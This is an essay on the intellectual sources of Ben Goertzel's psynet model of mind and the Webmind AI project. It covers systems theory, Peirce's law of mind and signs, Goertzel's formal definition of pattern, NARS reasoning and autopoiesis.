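# The intellectual sources of Goertzel's psynet model, and what they implied for steering Webmind

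## Ben Goertzel, Webmind and the idea of a self-organizing mind

The psynet model is a theory of mind that the mathematician Ben Goertzel developed in the 1990s. It describes a mind as a network of small processes that recognize patterns in one another, create new processes from those patterns, and form thoughts, memories and a self without an overall plan. Between 1997 and 2001, a New York start-up called Webmind Inc. tried to build a general artificial intelligence, the Webmind AI Engine, based on the theory. The company ran out of money before the program could hold a conversation. Its builders believed that a mind has to organize itself, but they still had to choose the program's goals.

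### A mathematician in search of a theory

Goertzel started university at 15, and at 18 he was a graduate student at the Courant Institute, New York University's mathematics institute. There he took a course on the neuron from the mathematician Charles Peskin, which covered the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. These describe how electrically charged particles flowing through a single nerve cell's membrane make the cell fire. In *How the Brain Does It*, a draft for a popular book, Goertzel recalls asking what happens when a great many of these equations are coupled, and how they build up to thoughts. Peskin replied that no one really knew. Goertzel lost interest in the course and soon afterwards moved to Temple University, convinced that mathematics should be able to explain something about groups of neurons.

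Goertzel was drawn instead to half-forgotten library books on general systems theory, a research programme of the 1940s and 1950s that looked for principles common to all systems, living or mechanical. In an autobiographical chapter of *Unification of Science and Spirit*, Goertzel (1996) describes how he skipped a class on differential equations and lay on the grass in Washington Square Park, trying to draw a diagram of the mind. He realized that he would never finish the diagram, and that the attempt itself was the interesting part. He was looking for a pattern, something small and simple that could represent something large and complicated. He concluded that the mind must be a self-organizing network of patterns.

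By then most scientists had a low opinion of general systems theory. In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel (1994) defends it, arguing that the early systems theorists had good intuitions but could not test them without computers to simulate complicated processes. By his count, seven of the twelve recent pieces of work on complex systems that most impressed him relied almost entirely on computer simulation.

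He taught mathematics at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where by his account the department had little regard for his research. In December 1993 he left for the computer science department at Waikato in New Zealand, and some fourteen months later for the psychology department of the University of Western Australia. During these years he published four books. Goertzel (1997), in *From Complexity to Creativity*, sums up the sequence himself:

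- *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993) gave a philosophical and mathematical account of the mind, built on the idea of pattern and on theoretical computer science.
- *The Evolving Mind* (1993) analysed natural selection in the same terms and argued that thought, too, is an evolutionary process.
- *Chaotic Logic* (1994) added the "cognitive equation", a formula for how a mind changes from one moment to the next, and applied it to belief systems, language and personality.
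- *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) presented the combined theory as the psynet model ("psy" for mind, "net" for network) and tied it to other work on complex systems.

In the 1996 chapter, Goertzel offered the theory as a way of understanding things and conceded that no one had the technology to prove or disprove it. Five years later, in an essay on the end of his company, he admitted that he had struggled for years to make it a rigorous mathematical theory and had failed.

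### A company to seed the global brain

The company grew out of Goertzel's larger hope for a "global brain", a network with an intelligence beyond the human, which he expected to arise from the world's computers and communication lines. He thought that nobody could build such a network, since it had to emerge, but that somebody could seed it. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) describes the seed as a program that would read the information on the Internet, understand much of it, and put new information back, until the Net tipped into a different state.

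In late 1996, an article on this vision brought him into contact with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst. He returned to the United States in early 1997, and that August they incorporated Intelligenesis Corporation, later renamed Webmind Inc. Pazer was one of six co-founders and the first chief executive. In early 1998, her family supplied enough seed money for about three months. A *Wall Street Journal* column then attracted wealthy readers as investors, and the Internet boom brought in the rest of the money. One backer recommended the company to others as a fine "cocktail party investment", because even a failure would give them something to talk about.

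At its largest, the company had 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil. Its main business office was in New York. In March 2001, the division that built the AI Engine had roughly 30 people in Belo Horizonte, 14 in New York and one in Melbourne. The Brazilians were mostly software engineers and the New Yorkers mostly scientists, though the division of labour was loose. Webmind Inc. closed on April 2, 2001.

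Goertzel's *Digital Intuition*, the manuscript of those last weeks, gives the fullest statement of what all these people were trying to make. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. The Engine's environment was to be the Internet and its stores of text and figures. The Engine would converse in English about what it had read, about movements in financial markets, and about itself and its own ideas. It did not have to pass for a human being. Goertzel's *WebMind*, an early company paper, described the ambition in commercial terms, as Java software that "evolves its own 'digital intuition'" and uses it to pose and answer questions about information.

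Goertzel had practical reasons for choosing the Net. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an excerpt from a book he was writing with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, recounts his experience with supercomputers. The Cray in Las Vegas had many processors, but they all had to do the same thing at the same time, which suited arithmetic better than thinking. On the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer he used from Australia, each processor could do something different, but the machine was painfully awkward to program. Ordinary PCs were getting faster every year, and a network of them looked a little like a brain, with many units working independently and exchanging messages.

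The choice also answered a philosophical objection from Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that machines without bodies and feelings could never generalize from one situation to another. Goertzel agreed that a mind needs a world to explore and a body to explore it with, but he denied that the body had to resemble a human one. Webmind would use data feeds as eyes and the memory of certain machines as a body, and it would learn about its surroundings by acting in them.

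### Self-organization, emergence and attractors

Three ideas from the study of complex systems carry most of the theory.

In a self-organizing system, order arises from the interactions of the parts, without a plan imposed from outside. As a student, Goertzel thought of crystals, which he remembered from a children's book. When someone puts a seed crystal into a suitable solution, particles attach themselves to it until a regular solid has grown. The grower chooses the seed and the conditions but doesn't place the particles. Goertzel wondered whether a mind might grow in a computer in the same way, given the right seed and the right environment.

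A pattern is emergent when a whole has it but none of its parts has it alone. Goertzel's simplest example in *From Complexity to Creativity* is camouflage. A moth's wing and the bark of a tree are both mottled, but the match between them exists only in the two together. Mind, in his view, is a far richer kind of emergent pattern. Human minds emerge from brains, and in *Wild Computing*, Goertzel (1999) expected that an intelligence emerging from the Internet would have much in common with ours without copying it in every detail.

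An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, into which a changing system settles. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, which is the attractor. The starting points that lead there make up its basin. If a system has several attractors, small early differences can decide which one it reaches. In the videotape market, for example, each sale of a VHS or Betamax recorder made the next sale of the same format easier, so the market was likely to tip towards one format, but it was hard to predict which.

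Goertzel used the videotape case to illustrate feedback, but it also helps explain a claim that underlies much of his later thinking. He held that self-organizing systems are unpredictable in detail but "interestingly predictable on the level of structure". If he was right, someone who builds a mind of this kind may be able to predict what sort of order will form in it, but not which particular beliefs or habits will make up that order.

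### Between rules and neurons

When Goertzel came to artificial intelligence in the mid-1980s, he found two camps. One wrote programs that contained explicit facts and logical rules and reasoned by applying them. An early example, the General Problem Solver, took a goal such as solving a number puzzle and broke it into smaller and smaller subgoals until each could be achieved directly. The other camp built neural networks, which consist of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes one on if the total crosses a threshold. The network's knowledge is stored in the strengths of its connections, and it learns by adjusting them.

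Goertzel thought that each camp had mistaken a part of the mind for the whole. Rules were brittle. One well-known program defined an arch as three blocks, the third supported by two others that do not touch. That definition works for toy blocks but fails for a natural rock arch, which a clever three-year-old recognizes at once. The Cyc project, which Doug Lenat began in 1984, tried to overcome this brittleness by having people write down millions of items of common sense. Goertzel objected that a mind can make intelligent use only of what it has worked out for itself.

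He had nearly the opposite complaint about neural networks, which he thought relied on learning for everything and had too little large-scale structure. The networks of the time were also tiny, with 50 to 10,000 units, and engineers had to prepare their inputs carefully. In his view, training such a network to solve a set problem revealed little about how a hundred billion neurons train themselves.

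Goertzel called his own history of the field "brief and biased", and he had a rival product. He conceded, though, that the contrast between the camps was less sharp than it looked. For example, a program might store concepts as points joined by relations, and reason that floors must be solid because people walk on them. The concept "floor" has its own labelled place in memory, as a rule-writer would want. But most of its meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, which in turn depend on further relations, much as in a neural network.

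Goertzel therefore looked for a level between the two, larger than the neuron and smaller than the abstract rule. He found it in the brain's modules, clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons that together perform one function, such as detecting edges in the visual field or helping to conjugate verbs. He thought a unit of this size was small enough to take part in self-organization and large enough to mean something. He thought of the node, the basic unit of the Webmind software, as corresponding to a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons. Each node had some rules for its behavior, which depended on its type, and the network of nodes could reorganize itself. The biological support for this was thin, as he partly acknowledged when he noted that the columns of cells behind many ideas about such groupings occur only in the primary regions of the cortex. He used the brain as a guide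 to design and did not try to copy it.

### The model in brief

According to the psynet model, a mind is a population of processes that can transform, create and destroy one another. Goertzel called them "magicians" in his books and "actors" in the software. Many of them recognize patterns, in the outside world or in other processes, and create new processes that embody those patterns. Some processes keep re-creating one another, forming a group that lasts while its members come and go. Thoughts, feelings and beliefs are groups of this kind. These groups join into larger attractors, and the whole network becomes a "dual network", in which a hierarchy of control lies over a web of associations. Because memory is limited, the mind must forget most of what it produces and reason from what remains. The mind's self consists of the processes that recognize the mind as a whole.

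The model is meant to hold for any mind, whatever it runs on, so it settles very little about a particular one. Goertzel grants that it would fit a vast number of possible AI systems. The model leaves goals especially open. The five principles in the 1997 book do not mention them. The eight-point version of 2001 describes thoughts that are "to some extent useful for the goals of the system", but does not specify what those goals are or where they come from.

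Goertzel wrote that the Engine was built to want to answer queries effectively, just as humans are built to want food and drink. After each answer, it was to get an assessment by asking the user or by counting how often the user had to rephrase the question. It was also meant to maximize its own happiness and, as far as possible, that of its users. But one group of actors was meant to help the system set its own goals, and a later version was to understand and rewrite its own source code. Goertzel thought the health of the whole mind depended on the balance between hierarchy and association, which could not easily be engineered: "It has to evolve - it has to be an attractor."

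A programmer can write down a goal, such as answering queries well, but on this theory no programmer can write down the network in which that goal has to operate, because a mind's order must arise by itself. This raises the question of what a mind's builders can decide about its goals.

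## Peirce's law of mind and the definition of pattern

Goertzel's theory starts with patterns, and goals come later. His idea of a pattern goes back to Charles S. Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher, logician and scientist who believed that all mental activity follows a single law. Goertzel adopted this law, along with Peirce's account of signs and his most general categories, and tried to turn them into things a program could calculate.

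### Ideas that spread

In *The Law of Mind*, published in the philosophical journal *The Monist* in July 1892, Peirce proposed as a law that ideas tend to spread continuously and affect other ideas. As an idea spreads, it loses intensity and the power to affect others, but it gains generality and fuses with the ideas around it. Peirce gave the example of his memory of a cardinal he had seen in his robes many years earlier. His memory of the colour had faded, though he did not remember the colour itself as faded. The memory now included so many neighbouring hues that he could no longer pick out the one he had seen.

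He also gave a physical example, the slime mould, which he thought could feel. Irritating one spot on a resting slime mould starts activity there, which gradually spreads without any centre directing it. Irritating another spot starts a second area of activity, and the effects add up where the two areas overlap.

Goertzel restated the law as a rule that a magician passes some of its attention to other magicians with which it shares meaning. "Attention" here means permission to act on other magicians. Goertzel saw that the rule resembled the way signals pass through a neural network, but he wanted it because it mattered psychologically, whether or not it matched the brain. Webmind implemented the rule as spreading activation, in which activity at one node of a network raises the activity of its neighbours. By Goertzel's account, the team eventually wrote two such processes, one to allocate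 attention and one to detect associations between concepts.

This rule leaves out part of Peirce's law. For Peirce, the spreading itself makes an idea more general, but when one magician passes attention to another, neither becomes more general. In the psynet model, generality comes from a separate step, the creation of new magicians from recognized patterns.

In *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993), Goertzel quotes a shorter version of Peirce's law, "the tendency to take habits", and makes it central to his theory, though he prefers to speak of patterns. In Peirce's 1892 essay, habit is only a special case of the law, in which a general idea gains the power to set off a reaction. Peirce insisted that a mind that has reacted in one way is more likely, but not certain, to react that way again. If it had to, no new habits could form and its intellectual life would soon end. Goertzel kept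 this element of chance. He held that a mind always contains some randomness, meaning activity in which it can detect no pattern.

### Signs and the number three

Peirce thought that every sign involves three things: the sign itself, the object it stands for, and the "interpretant", which is the effect the sign has on whoever understands it. Smoke, for example, is a sign of fire, and the interpretant is the thought of fire in someone who sees the smoke.

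This account rested on a more general scheme, which Peirce set out in *A Guess at the Riddle*, a manuscript of 1887–88. He sorted everything into First, Second and Third. A First is what it is without reference to anything else, like the world as Adam saw it when he first opened his eyes, before he had drawn any distinctions. A Second is what it is because of something else. Peirce's example was a hard fact, which people run up against and cannot think away. A Third brings two things into relation, as a representation does when it mediates between a mind and an external object.

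Peirce argued that nobody can build a Third out of relations between pairs. When Ann gives Ben a book, she parts with it, he receives it, and she makes him richer. All three statements could be true without Ann having given Ben the book, because giving requires them to form a single fact. But he saw no need to go on to a Fourth. When Ann sells Ben the book for ten dollars, the fact has four terms, but it splits into two facts with three terms each: Ann makes a certain transaction with Ben, and that transaction is a sale of the book for ten dollars. He compared this to how roads with three-way forks can join into a network with any number of ends, while straight roads laid end to end never have more than two.

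Goertzel wrote the three-part sign as a formula, C(B) = A. The entity B represents A, and C is the process that recognizes this by transforming B into A. For example, if B is the instruction "Print '01' twenty times", C is the computer that carries it out and A is the resulting string of forty digits.

Goertzel later added a Fourth category, synergy, at the suggestion of the philosopher Kent Palmer. Palmer distinguished four levels of being, the highest of which, "wild being", arises when many emergent things interact. Goertzel applied this scheme to both the brain and the Internet. Peirce's argument about the sale counts against treating synergy as a new category. When two things A and B join, they form a whole, which Goertzel writes A#B. A process can then recognize some pattern P as representing that whole. Joining relates A, B and A#B, and recognition relates P, the process and A#B. Synergy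 therefore reduces, like the sale, to two three-part relations that share a term.

However, Goertzel needed joining as well as the formula for signs. The formula, C(B) = A, describes how one thing transforms another but not how things combine, and emergent patterns cannot exist without combination. Peirce conceded that numbers above three could yield interesting special configurations, and synergy is probably best understood as one of these.

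### Pattern as a short cut

Before any of his books appeared, Goertzel introduced a formal definition of pattern in *Measuring static complexity* (1992), a mathematics paper he submitted in 1990. He was responding to a standard measure of complexity from computer science, which Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff had devised independently. It defines a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion repetitions of "01" are therefore very simple, because a one-line program can print them. A sequence with no regularity is as complex as a sequence can be, because the only way to produce it is to write "Print" followed by the whole sequence. Goertzel thought this measured a lack of structure, and he wanted to measure structure itself.

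His definition needs a way of combining two things and a way of measuring how complex each thing is. A pattern in x is a pair (y, z), where y is a process and z is something for it to work on. The pair must meet two conditions. Applying y to z has to yield x, and doing so has to cost less than x itself:

a|y| + b|z| + cC(y,z) < |x|

Here |x| is the complexity of x, and C(y,z) is the effort of getting x from the pair. (This C is different from the process C in the formula for signs.) The weights a, b and c determine how much each term counts. The same definition appears in *The Evolving Mind* (1993), where Goertzel explains that the pair is a short cut to x.

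A pattern's intensity is the proportion of x's complexity that the short cut saves:

IN = (|x| − [a|y| + b|z| + cC(y,z)]) / |x|

The intensity is above zero whenever there is a pattern, and it can never exceed 1.

Goertzel's example is the 25-digit sequence 1000110001100011000110001, which is 10001 written five times. A simple machine can produce it by starting from 11111 and replacing each 1 with 10001. The replacement instruction takes 11 symbols in his notation and the starting sequence takes 5. If effort has a weight of 0 and the other weights are 1, the total is 16. Since 16 is less than 25, there is a pattern, with an intensity of 9/25, or 0.36. If each of the five replacements adds 1 for effort, the total rises to 21 and the intensity falls to 4/25, or 0.16, so the pattern is worth less to a mind with limited computing time.

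Goertzel also allowed approximate patterns, because requiring an exact match can exclude much simpler descriptions. Suppose that x has a complexity of 1,000, and that one pair reproduces it exactly with a total complexity of 900, while another comes very close with a total complexity of 10. Under the strict definition, only the first pair is a pattern in x. For approximate patterns, Goertzel multiplied the total complexity by one plus the distance between x and the approximation. If the second pair misses by a distance of 1, its total complexity doubles to 20 and its intensity is 0.98, compared with 0.1 for the exact pair.

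Goertzel's definition leaves open what counts as a small distance. A 2002 message titled *Patterns and intelligence* on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, raised this problem. Two programs may compute the same series of numbers by different methods and look nothing alike, while two others may be identical except for one instruction blanked out in the second. The second pair look much more alike, but the first pair would better serve someone who needs the numbers. The message proposed that Y is a pattern in X if it gives a useful approximation of X and takes less computation. Usefulness depends on a purpose, so on this definition a mind's goals would help decide which patterns it has, whereas Goertzel's definition doesn't involve goals.

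Goertzel also used patterns to measure complexity. The structural complexity of a thing is the total amount of pattern in it, with any overlap counted only once. A random sequence then scores low, as he wanted, and a person scores higher than a tree, because there are more insightful things to say about a person. No program can calculate this total, since that would mean finding every possible pattern. In practice, a mind or a program can look only for certain kinds of pattern, such as repeated sequences, and will miss the rest.

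### Shared meaning

Goertzel defined the meaning of a thing as the set of all patterns associated with it. The set includes the patterns in the thing itself, those that emerge when it combines with something else, and whatever occurred near it in time and space. Peirce's essay mentions two traditional ways in which one idea calls up another, similarity and contiguity, and this definition includes both.

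If attention flows between magicians that share meaning, the theory must include a measure of how much they share. Goertzel gave three formulas, in which m(A) stands for the meaning of A. For example, suppose A has patterns 1 to 6, B has patterns 4 to 9, and two new patterns appear when A and B combine. Before they combine, A and B have nine different patterns between them, three of which they share.

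| Kind of sharing | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | [m(A) ∩ m(B)] / [m(A) ∪ m(B)] | 3/9 |
| Asymmetric | m(A) / [m(A) ∪ m(B)] | 6/9 |
| Emergent | [m(A#B) − m(A) − m(B)] / [m(A) ∪ m(B)] | 2/9 |

The example uses plain counts, but Goertzel used fuzzy sets, in which a pattern can belong to a meaning to some degree. A faint pattern therefore counts for less than a strong one.

Symmetric sharing measures how much two things resemble each other. Asymmetric sharing helps describe hierarchies. If B had only patterns 4 to 6, A would contain all of B's meaning and score 6/6, while B would score 3/6 by the same formula. Emergent sharing can link two things that have little in common but form something new together.

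The asymmetric formula is flawed because it doesn't measure overlap. If A had patterns 1 to 6 and B had patterns 7 to 12, the formula would give 6/12 even though they shared no patterns. A magician with a hundred patterns would score about 0.99 with any magician that had only one, whether or not they shared it. Taken literally, the rule would direct attention according to how many patterns a magician has, even where it shares none of them. Using the proportion of B's patterns that A also has would avoid this. That proportion is 3/6 in the original example and zero when nothing overlaps.

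### Reasoning from counted evidence

Peirce's ideas also influenced Webmind through Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee. Wang had spent about a decade developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which inspired much of Webmind's reasoning module. Goertzel called Wang's logic "Peirce-inspired".

Peirce recognized three kinds of inference, and in *The Law of Mind* he matched each to a way minds act. Deduction applies an existing habit. He thought even a frog's severed hind legs reason this way when someone pinches them. Induction forms a habit from repeated cases. Hypothesis, now usually called abduction, infers a thing from several of its signs. Peirce imagined meeting a man on a train who shares several opinions with the "mugwumps", a political type of the day, and concluding that the man is a mugwump and has their other traits too.

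NARS treats these as three ways of arranging the same statements:

- **Deduction:** robins are birds, and birds fly, so robins fly.
- **Induction:** robins are birds, and robins fly, so birds fly.
- **Abduction:** birds fly, and robins fly, so robins are birds.

Only deduction is safe, even if the premises are true. Bats also fly, for example, and the same abduction would make them birds. NARS deals with this by giving every statement two numbers, which record how much evidence the system has for it:

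frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

In these formulas, w is the total evidence, w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, and k is a constant, usually 1. After seeing a single bird that flies, the system gives "birds fly" a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. If nine out of ten birds fly, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. With ninety out of a hundred, the frequency remains 0.9 and the confidence rises to about 0.99. The confidence never reaches 1, so further evidence can always change the system's estimate. One induction or abduction counts as at most one piece of evidence, which limits the confidence of its conclusion to 0.5 when k is 1.

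This suited Goertzel's view that a mind has to reason because it forgets. A mind may remember that birds fly and that flying things can fall, but not remember any bird that fell, so it has to infer that birds can fall. The two numbers preserve some information about the observations after the mind has forgotten them. The team also built a second version of the module on its own Probabilistic Term Logic, which resembled NARS but was based on probability theory.

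NARS changes Peirce's ideas less than Goertzel's other borrowings do. It keeps Peirce's three kinds of inference and his view that induction and hypothesis yield only probable conclusions.

### How much of Peirce survives

Goertzel's formula keeps the idea that representation takes three terms, since B represents A only if some process connects them. But unlike Peirce, Goertzel also requires that the process reproduce the object and that the whole arrangement be simpler than the object. His definition therefore fits compressed descriptions very well and other signs less easily. Smoke leads an observer to think of fire, but no process can work out from the smoke what that particular fire was like. A person's name is much shorter than a description of the person, but it provides that description only to someone who already knows them. Goertzel could count that knowledge as part of the process,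 but the process would then be far more complex, and the whole arrangement might no longer be simpler than the object.

Goertzel's model leaves out the continuity that Peirce cared about most. Peirce wrote the 1892 essay to explain "synechism", his doctrine that continuity is of prime importance in philosophy. He argued that a past idea can affect the present only if it is still present to an infinitesimal degree, and that ideas could not otherwise connect. *Essential Architectonic Building Blocks*, a short commentary on the essay, also treats continuity as central and stresses that Peirce regarded ideas as living, overlapping feelings. Goertzel's magicians, by contrast, are separate processes that pass attention between them in finite amounts. Peirce also thought of matter as mind whose habits had become rigid, whereas Goertzel wanted a theory that would apply whatever a mind was made of.

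Peirce gave Goertzel a starting point, but most of the technical ideas came from elsewhere. *The Structure of Intelligence* lists four theories of complex systems that it draws on. They include Goertzel's own theory of pattern and Chaitin's algorithmic information theory, but not Peirce's theory of signs.

### Who measures simplicity?

Goertzel admitted that pattern and meaning are subjective, because they depend on who measures simplicity and on which transformations that person or mind allows. In *The Structure of Intelligence*, he gives the example of a large picture made of 25 copies of a small one, and measures a picture's complexity by the amount of black in it. The instructions for assembling the large picture take about 37 symbols and 24 operations, a total of 61. The copies therefore form a pattern only if the large picture contains over 61 more units of black than the small one.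 He remarks that this depends on the units. If the small picture is an inch square and half black, the difference is only 12 when measured in square inches, so there is no pattern, but there is one in square millimetres, where the difference is over 7,700.

The problem is less serious for long sequences. If a program of a million symbols produces a sequence on one type of computer, and 200,000 symbols are enough to make a second computer imitate the first, the sequence needs at most 1,200,000 symbols on the second. The extra 200,000 symbols are the same for every sequence, so they matter less as sequences get longer. But a mind often has to learn from a few short examples, and the choice of measure can then determine which patterns it sees. Goertzel's weights also remain a matter of choice for sequences of any length.

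People also differ in how they group things. *The Structure of Intelligence* describes a 1971 experiment in which Michael Cole and his colleagues asked Kpelle adults in West Africa to sort twenty familiar objects into groups. Western adults tend to put a knife with forks and spoons. The Kpelle adults sorted by use, which would put a knife with an orange. When the researchers asked them to sort as a stupid person would, they sorted the Western way.

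The builders of a mind would choose a measure of simplicity before they chose any goals. They supply the program's first measure and its first set of transformations, which determine the patterns it can find, and therefore what its magicians mean and where its attention goes. A distinction that matters to people, such as the difference between helping someone and harming them, would become a pattern for the program only if it made something simpler by the program's own measure, and the builders could not assume that it would.

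### Complex goals in complex environments

Goertzel's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment has the same dependence. *Intelligence, Mind*, one of his later accounts, explains that, other things being equal, a system is more intelligent the greater the total complexity of the goals it can achieve. Complexity means the amount of pattern, so it too depends on who is measuring. Dolphins may do very well at goals they find meaningful, even if they do badly at those people find meaningful. Goertzel concluded that the definition was useful mainly for comparing similar minds.

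Goertzel credits this definition to his 1993 book, *The Structure of Intelligence*, but that book's chapter on intelligence starts by defining intelligence as the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions. He took that definition from a 1975 book on robots by Nels Winkless and Iben Browning. He represents appropriateness by a function, A, that scores each state of a system in each situation. An intelligent system is good at achieving high scores in environments whose details it can't predict. But the environment must be partly predictable, because recognizing patterns is useful only if past patterns reveal something about future ones.

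Some scores are trivially easy to maximize, so Goertzel multiplied a system's success on each possible A by the difficulty of that A, and took the highest result as the system's intelligence. A system that pursues one difficult goal well can therefore count as highly intelligent, whether or not anyone would want it to pursue that goal. He acknowledged that there was no apparent way to estimate this quantity for any actual system. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) later took up the same problem. It extracted the common features of experts' informal definitions and turned them into a general measure for machines.

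Goertzel considered letting each system develop its own A instead of taking one as given. But defining what it means to develop an A intelligently would require a further standard, so he concluded that one "inevitably arrives at a value judgement".

In *The Law of Mind*, Peirce thought that a personality must be able to develop its ends as it lives, which makes this judgement harder to settle in advance. If all of a person's ends were already explicit, the person could not grow and would only carry out fixed purposes, which Peirce called mechanical. By that standard, builders who specified A completely would have made a mechanism, but builders who left it open would still need some way to judge the ends the system developed.

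## Autopoiesis and thoughts that produce themselves

Peirce wanted a personality to be able to grow, but a growing mind must also hold together as its contents change. Goertzel took his account of how it does so from biology. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek words for "self" and "making", in the early 1970s to describe how a living thing continually produces its own parts. Goertzel came across the idea as a graduate student, in library books on general systems theory, and came to regard every lasting thought as a system of this kind.

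### How a cell makes itself

In the 1960s, Maturana taught biology to medical students in Santiago, who kept asking him what all living things have had in common since life began. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he could not know when the list was complete unless he already knew what a living thing was. The answer given by Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, a book that includes an essay they first published in Chile in 1972, is that a living thing is a network of processes that produce components. These components must do two things:

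- Through their interactions, they continually regenerate the network that produced them.
- They make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist, by marking out where it begins and ends.

The model case is the living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce its molecules, including those of the membrane around it. The membrane keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. Food and waste pass through the membrane, but the cell produces its own parts.

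Maturana and Varela contrasted autopoietic systems with a car and a crystal. A car contains many processes, but none of them makes the car's parts, which come from a factory. A crystal is a fixed spatial arrangement of particles, and nothing in it has to keep producing them. The crystal example is awkward for Goertzel, who wrote that a self-producing system forms in just the same way as a crystal grows from a seed. His comparison explains how order can spread from a small beginning, but it omits the constant replacement of parts that the word "autopoiesis" was meant to capture.

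The idea did not depend on living material. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) demonstrated it in a computer simulation of a minimal case.

### What the outside world can do

According to Maturana and Varela, an autopoietic system has no inputs or outputs. Outside events disturb it and trigger internal changes that compensate for the disturbance, but the system's own structure determines what those changes are. If the system cannot compensate for a disturbance, it disintegrates.

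Maturana had reached a similar view through his research on colour vision in the 1960s. He and his colleagues could not explain the colours people see by matching light to activity in the nervous system, because many different mixtures of light look the same. They had more success relating retinal activity to the colours people reported. He concluded that the outside world only triggers activity that the nervous system determines. He also held that nothing in the working of the nervous system distinguishes perception from hallucination.

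Maturana and Varela denied that cells have inputs, even though cells take in food, but they allowed that an observer can describe a cell as a device with inputs and outputs. If the disturbances are regular enough, the cell can serve as a component of a larger system without any change to its own organization. Brewers, for example, supply yeast with sugar and warmth and collect the alcohol, while the yeast goes on making more yeast. Making alcohol is the brewer's purpose, because on this theory living systems have no purposes of their own.

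An outsider can therefore use or destroy a self-producing system but cannot directly dictate how it changes. If thoughts are such systems, anyone who wants to correct a thought faces the same limit.

### Magicians and structural conspiracies

Goertzel's version replaces molecules with magicians, the small processes that make up a mind in the psynet model. In his 1996 account, each magician acts, alone or with others close to it, and soon disappears. Its actions produce new magicians, which act in turn. Copying errors build up and make the whole very hard to predict.

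Some magicians have an "antimagician", which destroys them. In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel illustrates this with beliefs about a bird. One rule combines "it walks like a duck" and "it quacks like a duck" to produce "it is a duck". That belief then reproduces itself, so it persists from one day to the next. But if the mind learns that the bird is a goose, perhaps one that grew up among ducks, another rule produces the antimagician of "it is a duck". Goertzel also used antimagicians to represent competition. When two beliefs compete for the attention of the same higher process, producing one also produces an antimagician for the other.

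According to Goertzel, groups of magicians that keep re-creating one another bring order to what could easily be chaos. Some of these groups fall apart as soon as outside magicians interfere, while others survive. Goertzel called the robust groups "structural conspiracies" when their members recognize and create patterns, and he claimed that thoughts, feelings and beliefs all have this form.

### Deleting one process out of three

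One of Goertzel's examples has three processes and three rules:

- a and b make c
- b and c make a
- a and c make b

Suppose that someone outside the system objects to c and deletes it. What happens next depends on how long each process lasts, and Goertzel says only that magicians perish quickly. The two lifetimes in this table are illustrative and do not come from him. Every pair present at one step makes its product, which appears at the next step. All three processes are new when c is deleted.

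| | Each process lasts one step | Each process lasts two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Just after the deletion | a, b | a, b |
| One step later | c | a, b, c |
| Two steps later | nothing | a, b, c |

In the first case, a and b make a new c and then expire. The new c has no partner, so it makes nothing, and the system dies. In the second case, a and b are still there when the new c appears, so the three continue as before and deleting c has no lasting effect.

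A more persistent person could delete c again at the next step. By then a and b are in their last step, and without c nothing has replaced them. They make one final c, but it is the only one of the three left, and the system dies. This person has also failed if the aim was to remove only c. Under these rules a and b cannot last without c, so the deletion either has no lasting effect or destroys all three. To keep a and b, the person would have to supply something else that does c's job.

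The example shows that removing an unwanted element is different from removing what produces it. It doesn't show how hard real minds are to correct, because they would have many more processes and other ways of making each one.

Goertzel also tried to estimate when self-producing groups would arise by chance. He started from a result that the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi published in 1960. If points are linked at random, they form only small clusters as long as each has fewer than one link on average. Once the average passes one, a single large cluster appears. For magicians, Goertzel put the threshold at

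p = 1 / n^(t−1)

Here n is the number of magicians, t is the number involved in each rule, including the product, and p is the chance that a given possible rule holds. With 1,000 magicians and rules like those above, t is 3 and the threshold for p is one in a million. Goertzel argued that sizeable self-producing groups are unlikely below the threshold and soon become almost inevitable above it. If so, adding a few processes to a program could suddenly fill it with groups that maintain themselves.

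The calculation is only a rough guide, because it counts two magicians as linked even if one cannot make the other without help. In the three-process example, c is linked to both a and b but makes nothing on its own. Goertzel wrote that nobody had yet produced a really useful mathematical model of self-production, and he offered his work as one possible path towards one.

### Jane's beliefs

The most detailed case of a structural conspiracy in *Chaotic Logic* is the belief system of a woman Goertzel knew, whom he calls Jane. She ate almost nothing because she believed people were poisoning her food. She thought the same people had followed her over thousands of miles, revealed themselves by wearing the same colours as she did, and caused her problems at college and the pain in her leg.

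Goertzel reduced this to seven beliefs. The central one was that a group was conspiring against her. Three others were that her food tasted bad, her leg hurt badly and her friends and co-workers were unpleasant. The remaining three were that the conspiracy had caused each of these problems.

He then argued that the other beliefs could produce each of these. If a conspiracy explains three separate troubles, it is natural to generalize and conclude that one exists. Once she believes that, the conspiracy becomes the obvious explanation for the next bad meal. And someone who thinks her co-workers are plotting against her is more likely to find them unpleasant.

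Goertzel's definition of pattern explains why the poisoning seemed so plausible to Jane. A pattern has to be simpler than what it represents. For most people, a secret conspiracy is a complicated idea to add just to explain a few bad meals. Jane already believed in one, so "they did it" added almost no complexity and replaced a long list of separate explanations. What counts as a pattern for a mind therefore depends on what it already believes.

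She also used her beliefs to explain away attempts to correct them. Five years earlier, doctors had warned her that her leg would get worse unless she stopped putting extreme pressure on it, and she was now working as a dancer. When someone reminded her of this, she concluded that the person was either stupid or part of the conspiracy. The objection was a trigger in Maturana and Varela's sense, because her existing beliefs determined its effect.

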